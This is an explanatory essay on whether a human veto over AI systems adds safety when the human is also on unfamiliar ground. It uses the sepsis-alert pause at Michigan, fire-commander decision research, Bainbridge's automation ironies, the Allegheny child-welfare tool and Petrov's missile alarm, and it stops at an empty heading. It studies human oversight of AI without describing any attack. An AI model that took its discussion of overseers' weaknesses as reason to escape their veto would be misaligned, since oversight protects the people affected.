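# Whether a human veto over AI still adds safety when the human is also in unfamiliar territory

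## What a human veto is and when its holder is on unfamiliar ground

A human veto over an AI system is a person's power to stop something the system proposes to do or is already doing. The usual reason for having one is that machine-learning systems can fail in situations unlike those they learned from, and a person can catch the failure. But a situation that is new to the machine may be just as new to the person, and then the veto's benefit is much less clear.

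The University of Michigan's hospital ran into this in April 2020. It used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program from the health-records company Epic Systems that looks for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100, which is the percent chance of sepsis in the next six hours, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. At Michigan, a score of 6 set off an alert. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the version in use at the time as a regression with fixed coefficients, so the weight it gave each sign of illness stayed the same even if the mix of patients changed.

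Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts at Michigan and three other health systems before and after COVID-19 patients arrived. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients, because they had cancelled planned surgery, and 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses at Michigan reported more alerts than they could handle, and the hospital paused the alerts less than four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

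The people who stopped the machine had never seen COVID-19 before either. Doctors were treating critically ill patients without evidence on what worked. *Comparison of Early and Late Intubation in COVID-19* describes early protocols based on trial and error, theoretical calculation and analogy with similar illnesses. Doctors disagreed even about when to put a patient on a ventilator. *Effect of timing of intubation on clinical outcomes of critically ill patients* recounts that guidelines from China, the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia recommended doing it early, while other experts argued against it. One later study, *Clinical Outcomes of Early Versus Late Intubation in COVID-19 Patients*, found no significant link between the timing and poor outcomes.

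It is unknown whether the pause at Michigan helped patients. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, and one of them chaired the hospital committee that switched the model off. But Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy, and they point out that the patients who remained in hospital were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share of alerts. The pause may therefore have stopped warnings that some patients needed.

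### Stopping, replacing and taking over

A veto is the power to stop a machine's proposed or ongoing action without choosing what replaces it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes, for example, that the makers of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, design them to ask for approval as they work. If an agent proposes to delete a folder, the user only needs to judge that something is wrong to decline, and doesn't have to decide what should happen to the folder.

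An override replaces the machine's decision with the person's own. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, mentions a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a patient. The radiologist has to know what the scan shows, not just sense that the report is wrong. An override therefore requires a better answer than the machine's.

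In a takeover, a person assumes continuous control of a process the machine was running. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes a car that drives itself in freeway traffic jams until it reaches a crash scene it cannot handle. The car requests help, and the person takes the wheel and steers around the wreck. This requires skilled action over time, often at short notice, so the standard assumes that the person in the seat meets certain requirements. According to FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, that person must be qualified, able to operate the vehicle, and receptive both to the car's requests and to evident failures.

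Chiodo and colleagues have put part of this distinction into mathematics. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, model the machine as an oracle machine, a program that pauses at certain points and takes in an answer from outside, in this case from a person. They count a pause as a "real query" only if the person's answer can change which output the program produces. The power to halt the program with no output does not count. Their three arrangements then differ in the number of real queries:

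- With none, the program computes a fixed function of its input, T(x), and the person decides only between T(x) and nothing. A route planner that shows a driver a single route, to take or ignore, works like this.
- With exactly one, at the very end, the person's answer is the output. The planner shows several routes and the driver picks. (In computability theory this is a many-one reduction.)
- With more than one, and no limit fixed in advance, person and program work the answer out together. The planner asks when the driver must arrive and what there is to carry, and may end up suggesting the train. (This is a Turing reduction.)

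The arrangement with no real queries is a veto in the sense used here. Chiodo and colleagues call it "trivial monitoring", though they grant in a footnote that it may have a crucial safety role. The arrangement with a single final query is close to an override. Takeover has no exact counterpart in the scheme, because its difficulty depends on the skill and time it requires, and the formalism measures neither.

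European law also treats stopping an AI system and replacing its output as separate powers. In the July 2026 wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, one clause of the EU's AI Act covers the power to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and another covers a stop button or similar procedure. These duties concern "high-risk" systems. For those listed in the Act's Annex III, they will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

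Gaube and colleagues instead rank a handover, where a person steps in when the machine fails or reaches the edge of its competence, as the least demanding form of oversight, and error detection as harder. This makes sense if the hard part is working out when to step in, since a machine that signals its own limits removes that difficulty. But a handover is the most demanding form if the ranking is based on what the person must be able to do after stepping in.

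Even a bare veto depends on what its holder can see and how long they have to look. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's general plan cannot catch a mistake in one of its detailed commands. In the ten-level scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), one level gives the human only a limited time to veto the computer's action.

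### Unfamiliar to a model, unfamiliar to a person

A trained model learns from a collection of cases, which engineers treat as a sample from a probability distribution. The distribution describes which kinds of case occur and how often. A new case is out of distribution, or in everyday terms unfamiliar, when it is unlike the cases the model learned from. Finlayson and colleagues use the term "dataset shift" for situations where the cases a model is used on no longer match those its developers built it on, and its performance suffers.

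Sometimes the input is unusual. For example, surgeons' pen marks on the skin can cause a program to misclassify skin lesions. In other cases, every input looks normal but its meaning has changed. A fever in April 2020 looked like any other fever on a chart, but it had become a much weaker sign of bacterial sepsis. Finlayson and colleagues explain the trouble at Michigan this way. A check for unusual inputs alone could miss this kind of change.

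The human counterpart to a model's training data is the set of cases a person has trained on or lived through. Much of expert skill is recognising a situation as one of a known type, which is the core of the psychologist Gary Klein's model of the recognition-primed decision. The parallel with a trained model is loose, because people can also reason from general knowledge to a case they have never met. But such reasoning can lead to opposing conclusions, as in the dispute over ventilators, where both camps argued from the physiology of breathing.

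Someone can also be in a situation that is only partly unfamiliar. The Michigan nurses had no experience of COVID-19, but they knew how many sepsis alerts an ordinary shift brings. They complained about the number of alerts, which they could judge without understanding the new disease. They did need to understand it to decide whether a given feverish patient had bacterial sepsis.

The AI and the human can each be on familiar or unfamiliar ground, which makes four combinations. The brain-scan example is invented, and the others are based on the cases above.

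| | Person on familiar ground | Person on unfamiliar ground |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine on familiar ground** | Bacterial sepsis on an ordinary ward before the pandemic | A type of brain bleed that is common in the machine's training data but new to a junior doctor |
| **Machine on unfamiliar ground** | Pen marks that mislead a skin-lesion program but that a dermatologist recognises as ink | COVID-19 in the spring of 2020 |

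The standard justification for a veto fits the pen marks case, where the person has knowledge that the machine lacks. In the brain bleed case, the machine is on familiar ground and the doctor is not, so the risk is that an inexperienced doctor rejects a sound finding. On an ordinary ward, both are on familiar ground and the veto is there for occasional slips. The subject here is the remaining case, in which both are on unfamiliar ground. Gaube and colleagues write that the capacity to intervene depends on enough understanding to recognise when action is needed and enough control to carry it out. A stop button gives control to the overseer, the person who watches the machine and holds the veto. It is an open question whether the overseer still understands enough to recognise when to use it.

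### What happens after the stop

A fallback is whatever follows a veto, such as doing nothing, holding position or handing control to a person. At Michigan it was care without the alerts. The term is narrower in automated driving. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025) uses it for a person taking over the driving, or the system bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition", after a failure or on leaving the conditions it was built for. One can also follow the other. In a sequence from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the person is supposed to take over first, and if that does not happen the car may stop in its lane. A proposal for United Nations guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, allows several end states, from stopping in lane to driving to the nearest parking spot,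 which are far from equally safe on a busy road.

The AI Act requires that the stop procedure bring a system to a halt "in a safe state", but in an emergency the system may have no safe state within reach. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and the delays added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) gave more emphasis to the cars' loss of contact with their remote staff, since the power cut also took down mobile networks, and warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave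 hundreds of robotaxis frozen. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about outages so that they could proceed "more decisively".

In San Francisco, a car could stand still without anyone judging its plan to be wrong. A slow answer has the same effect as a veto when a machine waits for permission, but it lets the action through when the machine acts unless someone interrupts. Two systems can therefore give a person the same formal power and behave in opposite ways when that person is overloaded or unsure.

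### When a veto adds safety

A person who holds a veto may not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Finlayson and colleagues cite radiologists in breast screening who relied too heavily on a computer's detection aid and became worse at finding disease. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, objects that the Act's focus on makers neglects causes in a system's design and in the setting where people use it.

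Here, a veto adds safety if the system causes less expected harm with it than without it. Expected harm is the severity of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all possible harms. Gaube and colleagues similarly judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this test, a veto can add safety even if it misses many errors. It can also stop some dangerous actions without adding safety overall, if it blocks enough sound ones or if the fallback is bad enough. Applying the test to the Michigan case would require knowing how many cases of sepsis the silenced alerts would have caught in time, and how much good the nurses did with the attention they got back. Vetoes serve other purposes too, such as giving someone legal responsibility for the outcome, but that responsibility doesn't necessarily make the machine safer.

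People hold three main views on what should happen when a machine and its human overseer are both on unfamiliar ground. The first is that the person should keep the veto, because seeing that something is wrong is easier than knowing what to do about it. The second is that people should have to accept the machine's decision, because their interventions in such situations do more harm than good. The third is that the system should stop automatically once it detects that the situation is unfamiliar, without relying on either party's judgement of the case.

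## How experts decide by recognising patterns and why this fails in new situations

The case for keeping the veto assumes that people can notice problems they don't know how to fix. Research on expert decisions gives this some support, but it also explains why experts make mistakes in situations they have never encountered. Much of this research goes back to interviews with fire commanders in 1985.

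### One option at a time

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) found that fire commanders with only seconds to decide usually thought of one option and used it. The textbook method, which is to list the options, score each one on every criterion and pick the highest total, takes far too long at a fire. The researchers had expected commanders to shorten it by comparing just two options. They had thought this hypothesis was radical, but the results led them to call it "too conservative".

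The study covered 26 officers with an average of 23 years in the job. The 32 incidents they described were mostly fires and were chosen for being difficult or unusual. The researchers found 156 decision points in these incidents, meaning moments when the officer could have done something else. Officers compared options side by side at fewer than 12% of these points. At 127 of them, they relied on matching the situation to a familiar type. Many insisted that they hadn't made a decision at all, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives.

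Klein's name for this is the recognition-primed decision. It works roughly as follows:

1. The commander takes in the scene, including the colour of the smoke, the layout of the building and who is at risk, and recognises it as a type built up from many earlier fires.
2. The type brings with it expectations about what will happen next, and a short queue of actions with the most typical one first.
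3. If there is time, the commander tests the first action by imagining the crew carrying it out.
4. If the action works in imagination, the commander orders it. If there is a snag, the commander adjusts the action, or drops it and tries the next.

At one car crash, for example, the standard procedure was to cut the driver out with a hydraulic tool. The commander noticed that the roof supports had already snapped, and imagined pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, including the angle of the lift. He rehearsed this in his mind at least twice before giving the order, and it worked. The expectations in step 2 also matter. When water hits the seat of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. At a plastics factory it didn't, and the commander concluded that the fire was burning further inside.

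Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), trace the idea that expert choice is a kind of recognition to Adriaan de Groot's work on chess. He showed that grandmasters quickly see the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never consider them. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, which take strong players about a decade of serious play to learn. De Groot had also described players exploring one promising move in depth, much as the commander did with the car roof. But fire commanders sometimes face a truly new challenge, which chess masters hardly ever do.

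A commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging face down from a sign support on a highway overpass. The two standard harnesses both fasten from the front, and he imagined using each and rejected it. He then thought of the ladder belt, which firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder and which can fasten from behind. He decided in less than a minute. But a ladder belt is sized for a sturdy firefighter in a thick coat, and the woman slid through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have worked. Imagining an action is a good test only if the person knows what could make it fail, and in a new situation they often don't.

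This study is limited because the officers described their own thinking from memory, in some cases years later, and the researchers did not formally check whether different people would code the same interview in the same way. Klein and colleagues wrote that they were not presenting their data as firm evidence for the model. According to Kahneman and Klein, researchers have since replicated it among system designers, military commanders and managers of offshore oil installations, and others have tested it in the laboratory.

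The model describes how experts decide, but not how well they decide. The fireground study did not assess whether the decisions were correct. Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, while those in Kahneman's tradition compare experts' judgments with the best possible use of the same information. Simple formulas often outperform experts by this stricter standard.

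### When a hunch deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed. He and Klein began their joint paper expecting to disagree, but they ended up agreeing on most points. Both accept Simon's definition of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings up a memory that supplies the answer. Such a hunch deserves trust under two conditions.

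The first condition is that the environment offers valid cues, meaning that what a person can observe is reliably related to what happens next. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, but public information about a company gives almost no sign of where its share price will go, because the price already reflects it. The second condition is an adequate chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care had both. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, in some cases from cues that had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature.

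Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports is unexpectedly damaged. The firefighters have had years to learn the valid cues that fires generally offer, but no chance to learn how this building behaves. They will still have a feeling for how long it will stand, based on buildings with intact shielding. The smoke and the heat on the stairs may seem the same as in any other high-rise fire. This is the human version of the fever in April 2020, which looked normal but had a different meaning.

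People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment "wicked" if its feedback is misleading. His example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true. People who hold a veto over a machine face a milder version of this problem. They often never find out what the action they stopped would have done, so a needless veto can feel like a success.

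Even real expertise tends to be patchy, or "fractionated" in Kahneman and Klein's term. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think this is normal among professionals, and that both the professionals and the people watching them have difficulty seeing where the skill ends. An overseer with an excellent record in ordinary operation may therefore have no special skill in the cases the veto is meant for, and nobody will be able to tell this from the record.

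### Noticing a misfit without having an answer

Anomaly recognition means noticing that a situation fits no familiar type, whether or not one knows what to do about it. Klein and colleagues describe an officer who led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back, and directed water at it. The water had less effect than it should have. He backed off and tried again, and began to notice that the house was very hot and quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire had been in the basement directly below them.

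The officer put this down to a "sixth sense". The researchers' explanation is that heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together, and here they didn't. He could see that the pattern was broken but couldn't say what had broken it.

Kahneman and Klein distinguish the ability to spot an anomaly from the ability to tell whether one's own hunches are sound, which people often confuse with it. Experts can be good at spotting anomalies, which they do by comparing a situation with patterns in memory. But people, including experts, don't seem to be very good at judging their own hunches. A hunch that comes from long practice feels the same as one that comes from a crude rule of thumb. Confidence depends largely on whether the evidence is consistent, so a few flimsy facts that all point the same way can make a person very confident. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer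 training in the Israeli army. He felt sure that he could see who would do well, and he remained sure after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless.

A veto could therefore still be useful where an override is not. The officer only had to see that something was badly wrong to order the crew out, but he would have had to know that the fire was in the basement to choose a better way of fighting it. Someone who overrides a machine in a new situation has to rely on whatever action comes to mind, and has no good way of telling whether it comes from skill.

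But the argument depends on having a fallback that is better than carrying on. Standing in the street was safe for the crew, but some emergencies have no safe fallback. In another of the incidents, a tank ruptured at an oil pumping station in midwinter and the oil caught fire, sending up flames more than 50 feet high. Fire companies came from six small towns, and none of them had seen anything like it. The chiefs had what the researchers called "no prototypes for action", and spent two days trying to work out what to do. They took the third day off just to plan. It took a week to contain the fire, largely thanks to consultants who had fought fires of that size before. The chiefs looked for help because they knew they were out of their depth, but they still didn't know how to stop the fire from spreading in the meantime.

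The misfit must also be evidence that the plan is wrong. In the burning house it was, because the plan was to put the fire out with water and the water wasn't working. In a situation that is new in every way, much will look odd even when the machine's proposed action is sound, so an overseer who vetoes whenever things look strange will stop good actions along with bad ones. In a case like the damaged skyscraper, nothing may look strange, and the overseer would then get no warning.

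It is also unclear how often people get this right. A misfit of this kind was decisive at only three of the 156 decision points. The study gives no count of officers who pulled their crews out unnecessarily, or who noticed nothing and stayed inside. The researchers did observe that fire commanders tend to fight a fire for too long because they are reluctant to give up on putting it out.

The ability probably varies between professions too. Weather forecasters and engineers usually refuse to judge matters outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein link this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. They are less optimistic about psychotherapists, finance professionals and intelligence analysts. These professionals get good feedback on their short-term judgements, which can make them overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

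### Keeping, questioning or replacing an interpretation

After noticing a misfit, a person still has to work out what is going on. Klein and three co-authors described this process in 2007 in their data-frame theory of sensemaking. Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, a blog post that quotes much of their chapter, explains that a frame is a story, map or other structure that a person uses to account for the facts. The person builds it from at most three or four anchoring facts, and it affects which other facts they notice and how they interpret them. Recognition can be seen as the case where a ready-made frame works at once. Commoncog treats sensemaking as what an expert falls back on when recognition fails, but adds that Klein has never explicitly put it that way.

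When a fact doesn't fit, a person can keep the frame and explain the fact away, question the frame and perhaps compare it with a rival, or drop it and build another. In one of the chapter's examples, a nurse was looking after a premature baby who had been doing well. At half past two the nurse noticed that the baby was limp and hardly responded to her mother, although the monitor readings and blood pressure were fine. By four o'clock the baby's colour had changed and there was undigested food in her stomach. The nurse wondered whether the feed hadn't settled because the mother had been holding her. By five the baby was grey, and the staff tried suppositories in case she was constipated. Repeat laboratory tests then confirmed an infection. The nurse quickly saw that something was wrong, but finding the cause took much longer.

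According to the theory, people are slow to replace a frame for several reasons. The frame guides their search for information, so most of what they find will agree with it. A fact that anchors one frame is hard to reuse as an anchor for another. Each awkward fact may have an innocent explanation, like the feed that hadn't settled, so a person can explain away a whole series of them without doubting the frame. Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, the report on the army research project behind the theory, call such explanations "knowledge shields". People also have to build a new frame from fragments of knowledge about cause and effect, and on unfamiliar ground they have few that apply.

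Stress probably slows this process, because building a new frame is deliberate work. Kahneman and Klein point out that monitoring one's own thinking takes effort and suffers when a person is also doing another demanding task. In an emergency, people usually have several such tasks. The effect of stress is an inference, because the experiments in the *FOCUS* report used written scenarios. Studies of surprised pilots come closer to testing it.

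The written scenarios provide some evidence about the gap between noticing and explaining. Sieck and colleagues gave one of them to laypeople, trained novices and people with field experience in information operations, the branch of the military that tries to influence what people in a conflict area think and do. It described a real problem in Kosovo, where American troops had been escorting a bus that took 60 to 80 Serb students to college each day. When the troops cut the escort from two armoured vehicles to one, and then to a single guard on the bus, ridership fell to 10.

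Most participants (73%) saw that the fall in riders was the main problem. Experience made no difference to this, but it did affect what they asked next. Of those who had worked in the field, 23% asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with 4% of the novices and 10% of the laypeople. Only three participants in total worked out the real reason, that the students' mothers wouldn't let them go.

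Many people noticed the drop in riders but few explained it, as we would expect if the argument for the veto were right. This is weak support, though, because the scenario gave the number of riders at each stage, which made the drop easy to spot, and included hardly any clue about the mothers.

In a second scenario, an Afghan governor had been seen with enemies of the United States. He was in fact trying to improve relations between rival groups. People with field experience were more likely than laypeople to question the evidence against him (77% versus 45%). They also started out more confident in their understanding (an average rating of 71 versus 53), although only 12% of them considered the true explanation. This fits Kahneman and Klein's point that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is right.

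It is less clear whether experts are better at letting go of a wrong frame. Commoncog, following Klein and his co-authors, reports that experts commit to a frame early and don't try to keep an open mind. Their frames come with specific expectations, so they notice sooner when events don't match. If this is right, an overseer should predict the result of the machine's action, because without a prediction they can't be surprised by what happens. But in the governor scenario, people with field experience considered more explanations than novices did and were more likely than laypeople to say that they should suspend judgement. Sieck and colleagues describe the evidence on experts and fixation as mixed.

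### How automation takes away practice

All of this assumes a well-practised overseer, and automation tends to take that practice away. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator to handle the situations they could not automate. These are usually the abnormal ones, which require the most skill.

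Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of just watching, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too. To cope with an unusual situation, an operator has to invent a new strategy, which requires a good understanding of the process. People gain that understanding by controlling the process and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

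Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that people who controlled a plant manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how it was behaving. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for this and must act on very little information.

These points weigh most heavily against takeover and override, but they also apply to a veto. An operator whose only job is to watch and call for help still has to know what correct behaviour looks like. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. The automation may also hide a developing fault, because a controller that keeps correcting for it can hold the readings steady, and the overseer sees a normal pattern until the fault is beyond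 control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Her most radical objection is that the overseer's task may be impossible in principle. If a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, no person can check its reasoning in real time. The overseer can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, even though the computer was brought in because human judgement was inadequate. This argument is persuasive when the overseer has to assess the decision itself, but less so when a bad decision has effects that a person can recognise independently, as with the number of alerts at Michigan.

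Simulator practice can replace some of the manual practice that operators lose to automation, and Bainbridge considered it necessary where they could not spend part of each shift in manual control. But unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, so for those she recommended training operators in general problem-solving strategies. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to act.

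## The case for keeping the human veto in situations new to everyone

An overseer can be worse than the machine at judging a new situation and still make the outcome safer, because the two may make mistakes in different cases. Most defences of the veto rest on this idea. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-welfare workers who used a faulty risk score and concluded that people can "help guard against harmful effects resulting from erroneous algorithmic recommendations". In a follow-up with the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) wrote that "human discretionary power can mitigate the risks of algorithmic errors".

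More recent defences make similar claims about AI in general. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues argue in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) that people can spot bad outputs and step in when a system fails, and that their presence keeps someone accountable. Gaube and colleagues write that many fields increasingly regard human oversight as a "critical—and perhaps final—safeguard".

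### How a weaker judge can help

Suppose a machine proposes a harmful action in 10 of every 100 new situations, and its overseer misjudges 30 of every 100 proposals. If their errors are independent, the overseer is no more likely to err when the machine does. The overseer then misses 30% of the harmful actions, so 3 get through instead of 10. The hit rate, the share of harmful machine actions that the overseer vetoes, is then 70%.

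The same overseer also vetoes 27 of the 90 sound actions, and the harm prevented may or may not justify that loss. The benefit also depends on the overseer's errors being independent of the AI's. If whatever misleads the AI also misleads the overseer, all 10 harmful actions could get through.

There is some reason to expect people and machines to fail independently. A database fault that corrupts a program's inputs doesn't affect someone listening to a caller, and a program doesn't get tired at the end of a night shift. This is less reassuring in a new situation, because the person and the program have often learned from the same past. Doctors and the sepsis model at Michigan had both learned to interpret fevers from patients who didn't have COVID-19.

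Even when people and machines do make different errors, a second opinion only helps if there is some way to tell which opinion to trust in a given case, and that may be hard. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a comparison between ordinary people's predictions of who would reoffend and those of COMPAS, a commercial program. The errors differed systematically, but the researchers couldn't use this to improve the predictions. In a medical diagnosis task, by contrast, other researchers sent some cases to the program and others to doctors, and the combination was more accurate than either alone.

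Recognising a machine's mistake is probably easier in some tasks than in others. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people can see when a program has labelled a dog as a cat, but are much less reliable at judging which students will succeed or which children are at risk. An overseer who has to predict the effects of a machine's action is making the second, less reliable kind of judgment.

### Facts the machine was never given

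The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in a 1954 book that statistical formulas generally predict at least as well as clinicians do. He also supplied the standard example of when to ignore a formula. A formula with a good record predicts whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but an observer knows that the man has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore its prediction, because broken legs are too rare to have shown up in the data and the formula doesn't account for them. Cases like this are one reason Kahneman and Klein agree that algorithms need human supervision.

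The example is persuasive because the observer is certain that the man's leg is broken, and everybody knows what a broken leg does to a person's plans. Suppose instead that the man has caught a disease nobody has seen before. The observer still knows something the formula leaves out, but has no idea whether the disease will keep the man at home.

The child-welfare study is a real case of people having facts that a program lacked. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where screeners decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of having to leave home reached 18, the tool displayed a flag, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

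The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect information. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores the screeners saw with the scores they should have seen. If the screeners had simply followed the displayed scores, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not that score was right.

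The screeners didn't rely only on the displayed score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and only around 30% of the rest. These investigations also seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the others.

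The screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They declined to investigate 34% of all flagged cases, and 43% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. These refusals are the closest the study comes to testing a veto, since the screeners were stopping an action the tool had proposed. In the more impressive result, for scores that were too low, the screeners overrode the tool by starting investigations that its scores provided little reason to start, which a stop button alone would not have let them do.

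The follow-up gives further reasons for caution. Fogliato and colleagues found only 41 cases with a mistaken flag among 10,946 referrals. These cases seem to have led to investigations more often and to services less often, which hints at automation bias, but there were too few of them to be sure. Most scoring errors were also small, with only 10% of cases off by more than 5 points.

The errors also weren't random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict their size from other features of a case, and the underestimated cases were riskier than correctly scored cases with the same true score. So the screeners may have responded to signs of danger in the call or the records without suspecting the tool. Their decisions still show that they didn't follow the tool blindly, but not that they could detect its errors.

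The direction in which people tend to depart from a recommendation also matters. Both papers cite Bushway and colleagues (2012), who studied how Maryland judges responded to sentencing recommendations that contained human mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but for violent offences they followed ones that were too lenient. The judges and the screeners each corrected one kind of error much better than the other, so a high rate of catching one kind of machine error may be weak evidence that people will catch another.

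The study's biggest limitation here is that the hotline was familiar to the screeners. Many had made these decisions for years without a score. They had the caller's account, the correct records and time to read them, and only the tool was working from abnormal inputs. The study supports keeping human discretion when only the machine is out of distribution.

Caseworkers also cite missing context when it is unclear whether they are right to. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports of maltreatment. Teams with access to a risk score tended to discount it when they disagreed with it, saying that the program gave too much weight to history and lacked context. The researchers found only two instances in which a high score changed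 a decision. These caseworkers were exercising independent judgement, but any disagreement with a program can be attributed to missing context, and a caseworker who does this every time gets no benefit from the program.

### Petrov and the five missiles

A better test would be a case new to both the machine and the person. The most famous candidate is from the early hours of 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre. A satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Relations between the two countries were very bad, as the Soviet air force had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. Instead, as the Sun Journal recounts, he called his superiors and reported a false alarm.

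Stanislav Petrov judged the missile alert false mainly because it showed too few missiles. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* explains that his briefings had repeatedly told him to expect a massive American strike. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he told *The Washington Post*, as quoted in a report held by the National Security Archive. He also doubted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The alert turned out to have been caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

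Petrov had never seen a nuclear attack, and neither had anyone else in his position. He was comparing the alert with what he had been taught, and the comparison can be written as a calculation. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a real attack after seeing the alert are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

P(five missiles reported | real attack) / P(five missiles reported | faulty system)

Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack would start with so few missiles 1% of the time and a faulty system would report so few 50% of the time. The ratio is then 1/50, so the report cuts the odds of an attack to a fiftieth of what they were. Petrov could reason this way without knowing anything about sunlight and clouds. The fire officer had the same advantage when he left the burning house without knowing about the basement.

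But the 1% came from his briefings. If American planners had favoured a small opening strike against Soviet commanders, five missiles would have been much weaker evidence of a fault. If the fault had shown 500 missiles on the screen, the alert would have matched his training, and he would have lost his best reason to doubt it.

Petrov's success shows that a person in a situation new to everyone can reject a machine's false report for a good reason, but not how often people do so. To judge that, we would need to know what other officers would have done with the same alert and what Petrov would have done in a real attack, since an officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right this time. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* describes his decision, made less than five minutes after the alert began, as largely a guess.

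It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov. Peace Magazine notes that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, so other people could have questioned it. By some accounts, Soviet strategy relied on surviving a first strike and then retaliating, and a warning alone would not have triggered a launch. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, asks whether the feat was "fact or fiction" and says the story is very popular in the Western media.

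### Keeping options open and someone answerable

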